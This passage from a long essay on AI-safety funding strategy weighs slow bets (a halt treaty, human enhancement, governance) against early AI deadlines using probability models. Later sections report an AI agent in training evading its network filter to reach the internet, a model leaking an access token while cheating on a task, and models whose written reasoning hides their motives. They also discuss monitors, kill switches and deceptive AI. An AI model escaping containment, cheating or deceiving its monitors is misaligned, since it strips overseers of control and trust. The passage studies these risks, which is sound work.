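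A successful halt could cause the same problem. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that couldn't handle the new date. Very little broke, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. After twenty years under a treaty without a disaster, voters might decide the same about superintelligence, just as the first enhanced children were about to start work.

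The halt campaign depends most on credibility, since it asks governments to give up something valuable because of a danger that hasn't arrived. It also has a reason to stress early dates for that danger, which attract attention but damage trust if they pass without it arriving. A governance institute would also lose some trust, because officials may not distinguish it from the campaigners, but it can still be useful by working on fraud, cyberattacks or unemployment.

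Enhancement needs credible AI forecasts mainly to attract donors who care about AI. Parents who want healthy or clever children don't need an opinion on superintelligence. But reprogenetics also depends on its own reputation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. Another scandal of that kind could set the field back years without affecting the treaty campaign.

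### The same donors and staff

There seem to be no published figures on how many donors fund all three bets, or how often people move between them. The bets do share some people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both a halt and enhancement, and Benson-Tilsen used to work at MIRI. Donors' opinions can also affect several organisations at once. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), for example, names misaligned AI as the biggest existential risk and concentrates on policy and advocacy. If donors with that view became more optimistic about alignment, halt campaigns and governance institutes could lose funding at the same time.

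Relying on the same donor can be just as risky. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a charitable fund that had committed about $160 million that year. Groups working on different approaches to AI safety lost expected grants in the same week, for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

The shortage of people should ease over time. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would double every three to seven years. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Forethought warns that the movement could fizzle out, lose its money or drift away from its original values.

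A shortage of staff is mainly a problem if advanced AI arrives soon, while funding could collapse at any time. Both are smaller risks for human enhancement, because it can recruit biologists who have never thought about AI and raise money from investors in fertility companies.

### How these conditions compare with the deadline

Suppose that every long future has a 30% chance of a political breakdown, perhaps because the two countries have become enemies or because nobody believes the warnings any more. The breakdown defeats the halt and governance work but doesn't affect enhancement. Without it, each bet has its usual 50% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

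0.4 × (0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 30.5%.

With no risk of a breakdown, the figure would be 35%. If a breakdown made enhancement fail too, it would be 24.5%, so enhancement's political independence adds six percentage points.

The deadline still matters more. If there were certain to be enough time, the chance of at least one success would rise from 30.5% to 76%, compared with 87.5% for three independent bets with unlimited time. If the longer wait also doubled the risk of a breakdown to 60%, the chance of at least one success would be 65%. A donor who wants to benefit from the extra years therefore has to spend some of the money on keeping the halt and governance work politically possible, for example by avoiding confident claims about dates and maintaining contacts in both countries.

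| Condition | Halt | Enhancement | Slow governance work | When it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China cooperation | Essential | Hardly needed | Needed for verification, less for national laws | Short or long futures |
| Concentrated chip supply | Essential for limits on computing | Not needed | Needed for rules based on computing power | Long futures, probably after 2030 |
| Alignment too hard for today's researchers | Worth less if this is false, unless researchers just need more time | Worth much less if this is false | Worth less if this is false | Probably long futures, which give researchers more time |
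| Money from AI shares | Helps the campaign, but can't replace political will | Needed for early laboratory work | Needed for years of salaries | Long futures, if the shares fall |
| Credible warnings | Essential | Needed mainly to attract donors worried about AI | Important, but other AI problems can keep it relevant | Long futures, including those with a successful halt |
| Shared donors and staff | Probably dependent | Less dependent, because it can use biologists and fertility investors | Probably dependent | Short futures for staff; any time for funding |

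## Is it a mistake to concentrate on futures with more time?

A donor who funds only slow bets may still be making the best use of the money. That depends on what the alternatives could achieve if time is short and what the slow bets could achieve if there is more time.

### Adding up the deadlines

To value a bet, take each possible deadline t and multiply three numbers: the probability of that deadline, the change the bet makes to the chance of survival if the deadline comes then, and the value of the future if people do survive. Then add up the results:

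value = Σ P(T = t) × Δ(t) × W(t).

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a deadline in year 3, a 30% chance of one in year 12 and a 20% chance of one in year 40, and that survival is worth the same in each case. An emergency plan raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point if the deadline comes in year 3 or 12, but is obsolete by year 40. It is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4 percentage points. A reprogenetics programme does nothing if the deadline comes in year 3 or 12, but raises the chance of survival by four percentage points if it comes in year 40, so it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. The programme is worth twice as much as the plan, despite an 80% chance that it does nothing.

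Someone who dismisses reprogenetics because AI will probably come first is looking only at P. (A halt is harder to value this way, because it changes the deadlines themselves. The donor has to work out the chance of survival with and without it.)

### Playing to your outs

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was so unlikely to survive that people should aim to die with dignity, by which he meant improving the odds of survival even if they stayed terrible. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the strategy but found the phrase demoralising. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. It means that a player who is far behind should plan for one of the few winning cards to turn up, however unlikely that is, because trying to limit the damage each turn nearly always ends in defeat.

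Benson-Tilsen applies the idea to timelines. "If AGI comes in five years, everyone dies," he wrote as TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks many people can't do anything useful in five years and should work on what could help in twenty or fifty instead of worrying about the five-year case. In his 2026 *FAQ*, he similarly said that people should still try to help in futures where AGI comes very soon, but that those futures have few outs unless alignment is easy.

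If he is right, Δ is close to zero for every available bet when the deadline is early. Early deadlines then don't affect which bet is best, however probable they are, and the donor is no worse off for the three bets failing together.

The logic is sound, but the premise has to hold for everything the donor could fund, including emergency plans and company rules. It also has to hold quite precisely, because even a small Δ has a large effect when early deadlines are likely. In the example above, the emergency plan would be the better choice if it added slightly more than one point instead of half a point.

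Benson-Tilsen also had long timelines when he first gave this advice. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, and his median date was around 2075. In his view, then, long futures were the most likely as well as offering the most ways to succeed. Someone who sees only a 7% chance of having 25 years can still follow his advice, but needs a much more effective slow bet to justify it.

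People may use the advice to justify wishful thinking. A donor might assume that AI will take 25 years, since otherwise all is lost, and then assume for the same reason that the biology will work, that the children will choose to study alignment, and that they will solve it. If each of these has an even chance, the whole plan has a 6% chance of working. Ladish accepts that any good plan may need several unlikely things to go right, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them. But he says people must remember that most possible games end in defeat. He also says they may have to spend most of their time looking for outs before they can play to one.

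A player can also think the game is going worse than it is. If they give up on ordinary play too soon, they may lose a game they would otherwise have won.

### How much does an early deadline cost a long project?

Ord makes a less desperate case for slow work in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another, because a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if he could ignore AI timelines.

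A project that loses a fifth of its value can easily still be the best one available. Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that even a 50% loss wouldn't matter much if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a faster one. Some valuable work also can't be done at the last minute, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising to a senior post in government. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and by 2026 it had more than 10,000 members.

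The same reasoning applies to longer projects, but they lose more of their expected value. The table shows how many times more useful a slow project must be, if it finishes in time, to match a fast one whose usefulness doesn't depend on when the deadline comes. Each figure is one divided by the chance that the slow project has enough time.

| Years until the project helps | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast, adjusted for November 2026 |
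|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 times | at least 3.2 times |
| 8 | about 1.5 times | about 5 times |
| 25 | about 3 times | at least 14 times |

Even 14 times is within the range that Ord mentioned, but it is harder to show that a project with 14 times the impact exists than to imagine one. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain their best option only about half the time once they consider timelines.

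The 80% figure is also a little too high, because it counts the book's full benefit as soon as year five has passed. If the deadline came in year six, the book would have had only a year of influence. Projects that grow lose even more, since most of their benefit comes late. Giving What We Can would have done much less if its founders had only had five or six years.

People also avoid slow projects because they expect to feel foolish if AI makes years of work pointless. Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

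### Why short futures might deserve more effort

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a forum post by someone who was coming to expect AI sooner, suggests that each person's work might therefore be worth more in that case. Ord agrees that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late.

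Short futures are also easier to foresee. If AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as today, so a donor knows whom to brief. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord called the difficulty of seeing further ahead "nearsightedness". Someone who works on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

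Nearsightedness matters less for resources that are useful in many situations, such as money, political influence and trained people. A treaty clause about clusters of 16 H100s could be obsolete in ten years, but very able researchers would probably still be useful, whatever kind of AI is being built then. This objection is therefore weaker against enhancement than against detailed rules for today's chips.

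Short futures may also be more dangerous, because governments and researchers will have had less time to prepare. But that is a reason to work on them only if the work can reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Ladish both think about this in terms of odds, the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster. If a project doubles the odds, a 1% chance of survival rises to about 2%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 95% chance to 97.4%. The same improvement in the odds therefore raises the chance of survival most when survival is roughly as likely as disaster.

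Different estimates of the chance of survival could explain much of the disagreement. A pessimist might put that chance at 1% in short futures and 50% in long ones, and would therefore gain far more by working on the long ones. An optimist might put it at 60% and 95%, in which case doubling the odds adds 15 points in short futures and only 2.4 in long ones. Both are reasoning correctly from their own estimates, and they could agree completely about when AI will arrive.

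### Can the slow work wait?

Another argument for concentrating on short futures is that emergency work has to happen now or not at all, while people can turn to slower work later if AI turns out to be further away. Someone who spends five years on emergency plans and then finds that AI is still twenty years away has lost five years of slow work, but someone who does the slow work first may never get to the emergency plans.

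If many people can do the work at the same time, delay may do little harm. A government that wants more chip inspectors in 2035 could hire twice as many in 2031 to make up for having hired none in 2026. Delay does more harm when each stage has to follow another. Ord's 2014 essay compares this kind of work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to put up one storey before starting the next. He was unsure how early such work needed to start, because the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. Raising children is a much clearer case, because a child born in 2031 will be only ten in 2041, however much money donors have.

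Waiting reduces a slow project's chance of having enough time, by an amount that depends on the forecast. If the hazard rate is constant, a five-year wait reduces that chance by the same proportion whatever the project's lead time. The reduction is 23% at a hazard rate of 5% a year, and 41% at 10%.

The loss is much smaller for someone who expects AI either very soon or a long time from now. The earlier forecaster, who was 80% confident that current methods would quickly lead to dangerous AI, still gave a 12.1% chance of having 25 years. The chance of having 30 is 10.9%, so waiting five years before starting reprogenetics reduces its chance of having enough time by only about a tenth. If dangerous AI hasn't arrived after those five years, it is probably still far off. So even when the slow project has to wait for children to grow up, the waiting argument works best for people with very early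 medians, who are also the most likely to make it.

But someone who believes in a constant hazard rate can end up waiting forever. If nothing else has changed after five years, the deadline looks as far away as it did at the start, so any reason to wait another five years is as strong as before. A donor who plans to wait should decide in advance what would make them stop waiting, such as no company having automated its AI research by the end of 2029. Benson-Tilsen says he regrets spending the past decade on alignment instead of enhancement.

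Waiting is also worse if early work makes later work possible. Ord thought in 2014 that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. One compromise is to fund a small team now, so the field has experienced people and a research plan, and to save most of the money until the timing is clearer. This prevents another delay while the field trains its first researchers, though it doesn't shorten the time children take to grow up.

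### Forethought's estimate

Even if two bets reduce the risk equally, survival might be worth more in one future than in another. In January 2026 Forethought published a research note on this question, which Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, credits to Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- By the end of 2027, a leading American company probably gets there first, and AI then improves very fast. The world looks much as it does today, with no binding treaty.
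- By the end of 2035, the United States is probably still ahead, but China might have overtaken it. People have had years to get used to AI, perhaps including a slump in the industry.
- By the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI probably improves more slowly after automating its own research, so people may have an extended period in which they can use human-level AI to help them.

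MacAskill and Taylor leave aside how likely each date is and divide useful work into two kinds. The first reduces the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second makes a future without an AI takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover. Preventing an AI takeover therefore achieves less if a dictator then controls the world, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

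Taylor and MacAskill then estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Each makes separate guesses about four conditions and multiplies them. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
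| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is automated by 2045. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce the upper end from about 90% to 75%.) The main danger in 2027 is that a few people seize power before institutions can react, while by 2045 it is that China gains a decisive lead. Taylor puts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2045, and both authors think such a lead would carry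 about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power.

MacAskill and Taylor call several of these numbers "illegible guesses", and say that on a different day they might have ranked the short timeline first. They disagree about the value of the future by a factor of three to five, though both rank 2035 first. They think the figures matter less than the general point that people should ask what a future would be worth as well as how easily they could save it.

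MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Before accounting for how likely each timeline is, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one point on the 2035 timeline would do better to focus on the short timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With more time, they could build organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under safe human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend dates like 2045 to people who want to improve a future without a takeover, mainly because a takeover is less likely then.

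A donor can use this advice to defend slow governance work, but it gives reprogenetics little support. The enhanced children would become useful around 2051 at the earliest, after the longest of the three timelines. A donor also can't assume that a treaty halting AI development until 2035 would bring all the benefits of the 2035 scenario. Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly in longer timelines partly because long timelines are more likely if AI is hard to improve. A treaty would give institutions more time, but it wouldn't make AI harder to improve once the halt ended.

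A difference of 30–50% is small compared with the disagreement about what anyone can achieve in short futures. Doubling the chance of survival in those futures adds one percentage point by the pessimist's estimate and fifteen by the optimist's.

### Should altruists diversify?

People saving for retirement spread their investments because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A donor who wants humanity to survive doesn't have this reason to avoid risk, because a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth the same whether it comes from a dependable project or a long shot. If one bet did the most good per dollar no matter how much money it received, every donor should give only to that bet.

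Each extra dollar tends to do less good than the one before. Suppose every doubling of a field's budget brings the same benefit, and that doubling the budget for fast work is worth twice as much as doubling it for slow work. The best split is then two to one in favor of fast work. If donors spend $90 million on fast work and $10 million on slow work, the next dollar does four and a half times as much good in slow work, so even someone who thinks futures with less time matter more should give that dollar to slow work.

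Benson-Tilsen explained in 2023 that a field could become this unbalanced if each funder supports the top few projects on much the same list without checking what the others are doing. If all the funders think AI is coming within ten years, a project that would help only in thirty gets no money, even if they are right about the dates. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety may already be betting too heavily on early AI, but he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the full range of their work.

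Altruists should also diversify because one success may be enough, and bets that work in different futures don't duplicate each other.

Both are reasons for the field as a whole to spread its effort, but each person can still concentrate theirs. Ord told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should keep doing so, while those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. Similarly, a small donor can give everything to one neglected project, but a large foundation would soon use up the best opportunities in any one area.

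The best use of a single grant can depend on how likely people already are to survive a short future. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a short future and a 20% chance of a long one, and that survival is worth the same in both. A donor can fund an emergency programme that raises the odds of survival by a tenth in short futures, or a slow programme that does the same in long futures. If the chance of survival in long futures is 50%, the slow programme raises it to 52.4%, which adds 0.48 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. The emergency programme could add more or less than that, depending on the existing chance of survival in short futures.

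| Chance of survival in short futures | Value of emergency programme | Value of slow programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 0.48 points | Slow |
| 6.4% | 0.48 points | 0.48 points | Equal |
| 20% | 1.25 points | 0.48 points | Emergency |

The donor's forecast is that four futures out of five are short. At 1%, the donor should still fund work that could succeed in long futures, but at 20% the donor should fund the emergency programme.

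Few donors can be sure which of those figures is right. If a donor thinks the chance of survival in short futures is either 1% or 20%, the emergency programme is the better choice as long as the higher figure is at least 34% likely. So a donor can think short futures are probably hopeless and still do better by funding work on them.

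## What would hedge against an early deadline?

A donor can prepare for an early deadline by funding work that takes effect within months, such as safety research inside AI companies. The donor can also fund part of the slow work in advance, so that a treaty or an emergency law takes less time once governments want one. Fast work can be worth funding alongside the slow bets even if it isn't very promising. In the earlier example with q = 0.4 and p = 0.5, it could match the third slow bet with only a quarter of that bet's chance of success, though somebody would still have to find fast work that helps at all.

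### A plan for 2027

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) sketches a safety plan for an imagined AI company that will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He thought nobody had published a good enough plan for such a company, and he asked others to improve on his.

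He set two minimum aims. The company must protect its models well enough that thieves can't steal them and the models can't copy themselves out of its systems. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against its developers, because they will rely on it to make the next one safe. His top priorities were to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, monitor what the systems do, limit the damage an untrustworthy one could cause, and learn much more about how deception arises. He ranked basic research lower because two or three years might not be enough for it.

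Hobbhahn assumed that governments would sign no major treaty and that the United States and Britain would pass no major law. A reader pointed out that this left out everything that might make governments act, and suggested a second plan for the same few years. In it, people would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, practise briefing senior policymakers, and prepare governments to respond to an emergency. A donor could sensibly fund both plans, because the second could still work if the companies ignored Hobbhahn's.

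Some of this work takes longer than it appears to. Hobbhahn warned that the security a company needs when it automates its own research may take a few years to develop, so it will be ready in time only if the company starts before the security seems necessary.

His forecast that AI could replace a top researcher in 2027 is now close to the AI Futures Project's, and the companies have done some of what he asked. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, begin work as assessors on its premises in November, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.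 Security is less encouraging. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, as Stan recounts in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The training run didn't stop automatically, as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier OpenAI had adopted a rule that staff must pause a run at once if they can't dismiss an alert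 within 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. The company abandoned the run that had gone wrong and delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

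OpenAI now has a central system for stopping its research models. Its *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output, and the models also stop if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and agree to act, which could easily take longer in a real emergency.

A company can stop its most advanced work very quickly, and if it finds that its safeguards don't work, it can build better ones within weeks. This makes company safety rules a credible hedge against an early deadline.

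A halt would require much more than OpenAI's eleven-day pause, which the company began alone and planned to lift. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running during it, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"). No law required competitors to join. When OpenAI announced an earlier, two-week pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. By late September, though, Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they also argued for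 limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

Eleven days is enough time to repair a network filter, but a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead. The eleven-day pause is therefore little evidence of whether any company would accept a long one.

### The pessimists' reply

People who think alignment is very hard can answer that most fast bets also share a cause of failure. Monitoring, testing and training methods help only if today's researchers can align a powerful AI, or at least catch a misaligned one. If they can't, these measures all fail, however quickly a company adopts them.

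MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) makes a version of this case against five companies' published safety policies. MIRI argues that the policies fall short of basic risk assessment in mature fields, even though those fields deal with smaller disasters and with systems that can't actively undermine the assessment. OpenAI's monitors have a related weakness because they rely partly on models' written reasoning. Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always show a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their written reasoning.

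The formula for a shared deadline also describes this problem, if q now stands for the chance that alignment is within reach of present methods. Suppose a pessimist puts that chance at 20%, and that five safety measures would each work 30% of the time if so. The chance that at least one works is

0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 16.6%.

Independent measures with the same individual chances would give 26.6%. More importantly, no number of extra measures could raise the total above 20%.

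The fast bets still hedge the slow ones, because hard alignment and an early deadline are different conditions, but both can hold at once. If there is a 60% chance of an early deadline and, independently, an 80% chance that alignment is too hard for present methods, then both conditions hold in 48% of futures. Neither the slow bets nor the five safety measures help in those futures.

Michael Dickens sees the same weakness in the companies' plans. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (Dickens, 2026) lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to succeed, which he considers the best plan from any leading AI company. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. Dickens wants plans to include a second measure that works if the first one's condition is false, and a third that works if both of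 their conditions are false. He thinks Barnett and Scher's work comes closest, since they consider four different futures and what could go right in each.

Backing several safety bets helps only if they depend on different conditions. One of the eight conditions in Google's plan is met if the early AI that does research can be aligned, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. A very deceptive AI could rule out the first two together. Hobbhahn saw this problem in his own plan. He wanted strong evidence that its measures fail independently, or in opposite conditions, and suggested testing whether two kinds of monitor miss the same misbehaviour.

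An emergency stop avoids much of the problem, because people can switch off an AI they don't know how to align. It only gives them more time, and it has to come before the AI can resist. It also shouldn't depend entirely on catching the AI misbehaving, because although the September agent set off an alarm within minutes, a more capable one might hide what it was doing. A government could instead decide in advance to stop development at a set level of ability, such as the automation of AI research, even if every system seemed to be behaving well.

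A funder who is preparing for short timelines and is pessimistic about present safety methods should therefore prefer funding the power to stop AI over another monitoring tool. A funder who is optimistic about those methods has good reason to fund both.

### Preparing for a halt before leaders want one

In finance, an *option* is a contract that lets its holder buy something later at a price fixed today. The holder pays for the contract now and loses only that payment if they never use it. Preparing for a halt is similar. It takes resources now, and if a particular event (the trigger) happens, it shortens the wait that follows.

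The delays in the table are rough guesses, mostly from the timetables discussed earlier.

| Preparation | Cost now | Trigger | Delay if unprepared | Delay if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty and regular technical talks | Lawyers, diplomats and frequent revisions | Both leaders want a halt | 4½ years | 6 months |
| Verification tools and trained inspectors | Research, trial inspections and salaries | Governments agree on terms | 18 months | 9 months |
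| Standby law | Effort in Congress, then regular drills | Officials judge a system dangerous | 2–5 years, or months after a severe incident | Up to 3 months |
| Roadmap for adult enhancement | A small team and early experiments | A halt, or an experiment that works | 20 years | 10 years |

Preparing both the treaty and the inspections in advance would let a halt begin fifteen months after both leaders want one, instead of six years. If leaders become alarmed late, when the hazard rate is already 20% a year, the chance that dangerous AI hasn't arrived before the halt begins is 0.8⁶ = 26% without preparation and 0.8¹·²⁵ = 76% with it.

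If there is a 10% chance that the leaders ever want a halt in time, and a working halt raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the preparation is worth

0.10 × (0.757 − 0.262) × 20 = 0.99 points.

The donor has a 90% chance of getting nothing for the money. Even so, the preparation would be a better use of it than an alternative that adds 0.4 points, as long as the chance of the trigger was above about 4%.

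| Hazard rate after the trigger | Halt in time, unprepared | Halt in time, prepared | Value of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 94% | 0.41 points |
| 20% | 26% | 76% | 0.99 points |
| 50% | 2% | 42% | 0.81 points |

Preparing for a halt helps least at the lowest hazard rate, because an unprepared halt would probably come in time anyway. It helps more when danger is close, as a hedge should, but at extreme hazard rates even fifteen months is too long.

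Preparation also makes campaigning more valuable. At a 20% hazard rate, raising the chance of the trigger from 10% to 15% adds 0.26 points if nobody has prepared and 0.76 points if somebody has. A donor who already funds a halt campaign therefore has a strong reason to fund verification work too. Treaty texts already exist, so new money is probably better spent on inspectors and tools than on more drafting.

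American politicians have started work on standby laws. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. The same month Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works. Stan describes all three measures and reports an objection from experts that large models run in data centres around the world, and a company may not control all of them. A law of this kind would work best on training runs and internal use, where the developer knows which computers are involved.

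If the companies control the switch, the decision falls to the people who would lose the most money by using it. A politician might use it against a company they dislike. A clear trigger in the law would reduce both problems, though nobody can write one that fits every emergency.

Preparations also go out of date. A treaty's limits on computing need revision as algorithms improve, and trained inspectors find other jobs. Equipment that people rarely use may fail when they need it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. A donor will therefore probably have to pay for upkeep and drills every year, on top of the first grant.

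The donor can do least to speed up enhancement. Preparation does little for reprogenetics beyond the laboratory stage, because the children still need time to grow up. For enhancing adults, Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is the start of a roadmap. It compares the methods in what he calls a "table of made-up numbers", and he says money could speed up some existing projects and create others. A fuller roadmap would show which experiments depend on earlier ones and which result would justify a large programme.

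The programme in the earlier example needs ten two-year rounds of experiments. If a small team completed three rounds before the trigger and found that two others could run alongside the rest, only five would have to run in sequence, which would take ten years instead of twenty. That would just fit into the delay that Plan A aims for. The early work wouldn't help if dangerous AI arrived in year four and nobody had stopped it.

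### Who should work on what?

A simple example supports Delaney's advice that AI company staff should plan for short timelines and students for longer ones, even if they share a forecast. Suppose an engineer's emergency work at an AI company is worth 6 units if the deadline comes early, and their slow work is worth 4 units if it comes late. For a student, the values are 0.5 and 3. The engineer does more good with emergency work if the chance of an early deadline is above 40%, while the student does more good with it only if the chance is above 86%. Changes in their forecasts between 40% and 86% shouldn't change what either of them does.

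Officials who already advise ministers are in much the same position as the engineer. So are experienced evaluators, but somebody had to train them, so some of today's fast bets exist only because people made slower ones earlier. Apollo Research, for example, started in 2023, and about three years later its staff could work as assessors inside OpenAI.

Funders have more freedom than either, since money can go to any kind of work. Suppose two funders have $10 million each. One thinks there is a 20% chance of enough time for slow work, and the other thinks the chance is 60%. Suppose also that fast work helps only if time is short, that slow work helps only if there is enough time for it, and that each doubling of the total spent on one kind adds one percentage point to the chance of survival in the futures where it helps. Then the best share of any total to spend on slow work equals the probability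 that there is enough time for it.

If each funder acts as though nobody else were giving, the 20% funder gives $8 million to fast work and $2 million to slow work, and the 60% funder gives $4 million and $6 million. Together they spend $12 million on fast work and $8 million on slow work. If they plan jointly and use their average forecast of 40%, the split is the same. Joint planning would help only if a project was too large for either funder alone, such as a verification laboratory that needed the whole $8 million for slow work.

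Now suppose other donors already spend $80 million on fast work and $2 million on slow work.

| | Total for fast work | Total for slow work | Benefit on the 20% forecast | Benefit on the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the existing money | $92m | $10m | 0.63 points | 1.47 points |
| They plan around the existing money | $80m | $22m | 0.69 points | 2.08 points |

Both funders now do better by giving everything to slow work, including the one who thinks it has an 80% chance of coming too late. That funder would put only $1.6 million into fast work if they controlled the whole $20 million. The two don't need to settle their disagreement or speak to each other, because each would make the same choice after seeing what other donors had already given.

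Funders often don't check what others support. Benson-Tilsen finds this understandable in the *FAQ*, since they can't look up the existing allocation in any one place, or even in ten. A shared register of grants and staff would cost very little compared with the grants themselves, and would be useful to funders whatever their forecast. If it showed that fast work was the neglected kind, the same reasoning would lead both funders to support it.

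The example also assumes that slow work could use eleven times its present budget. A small field may not have enough good projects or experienced people to spend that much well. If slow work could use only $5 million more, the two funders should give it that amount and give the other $15 million to fast work.
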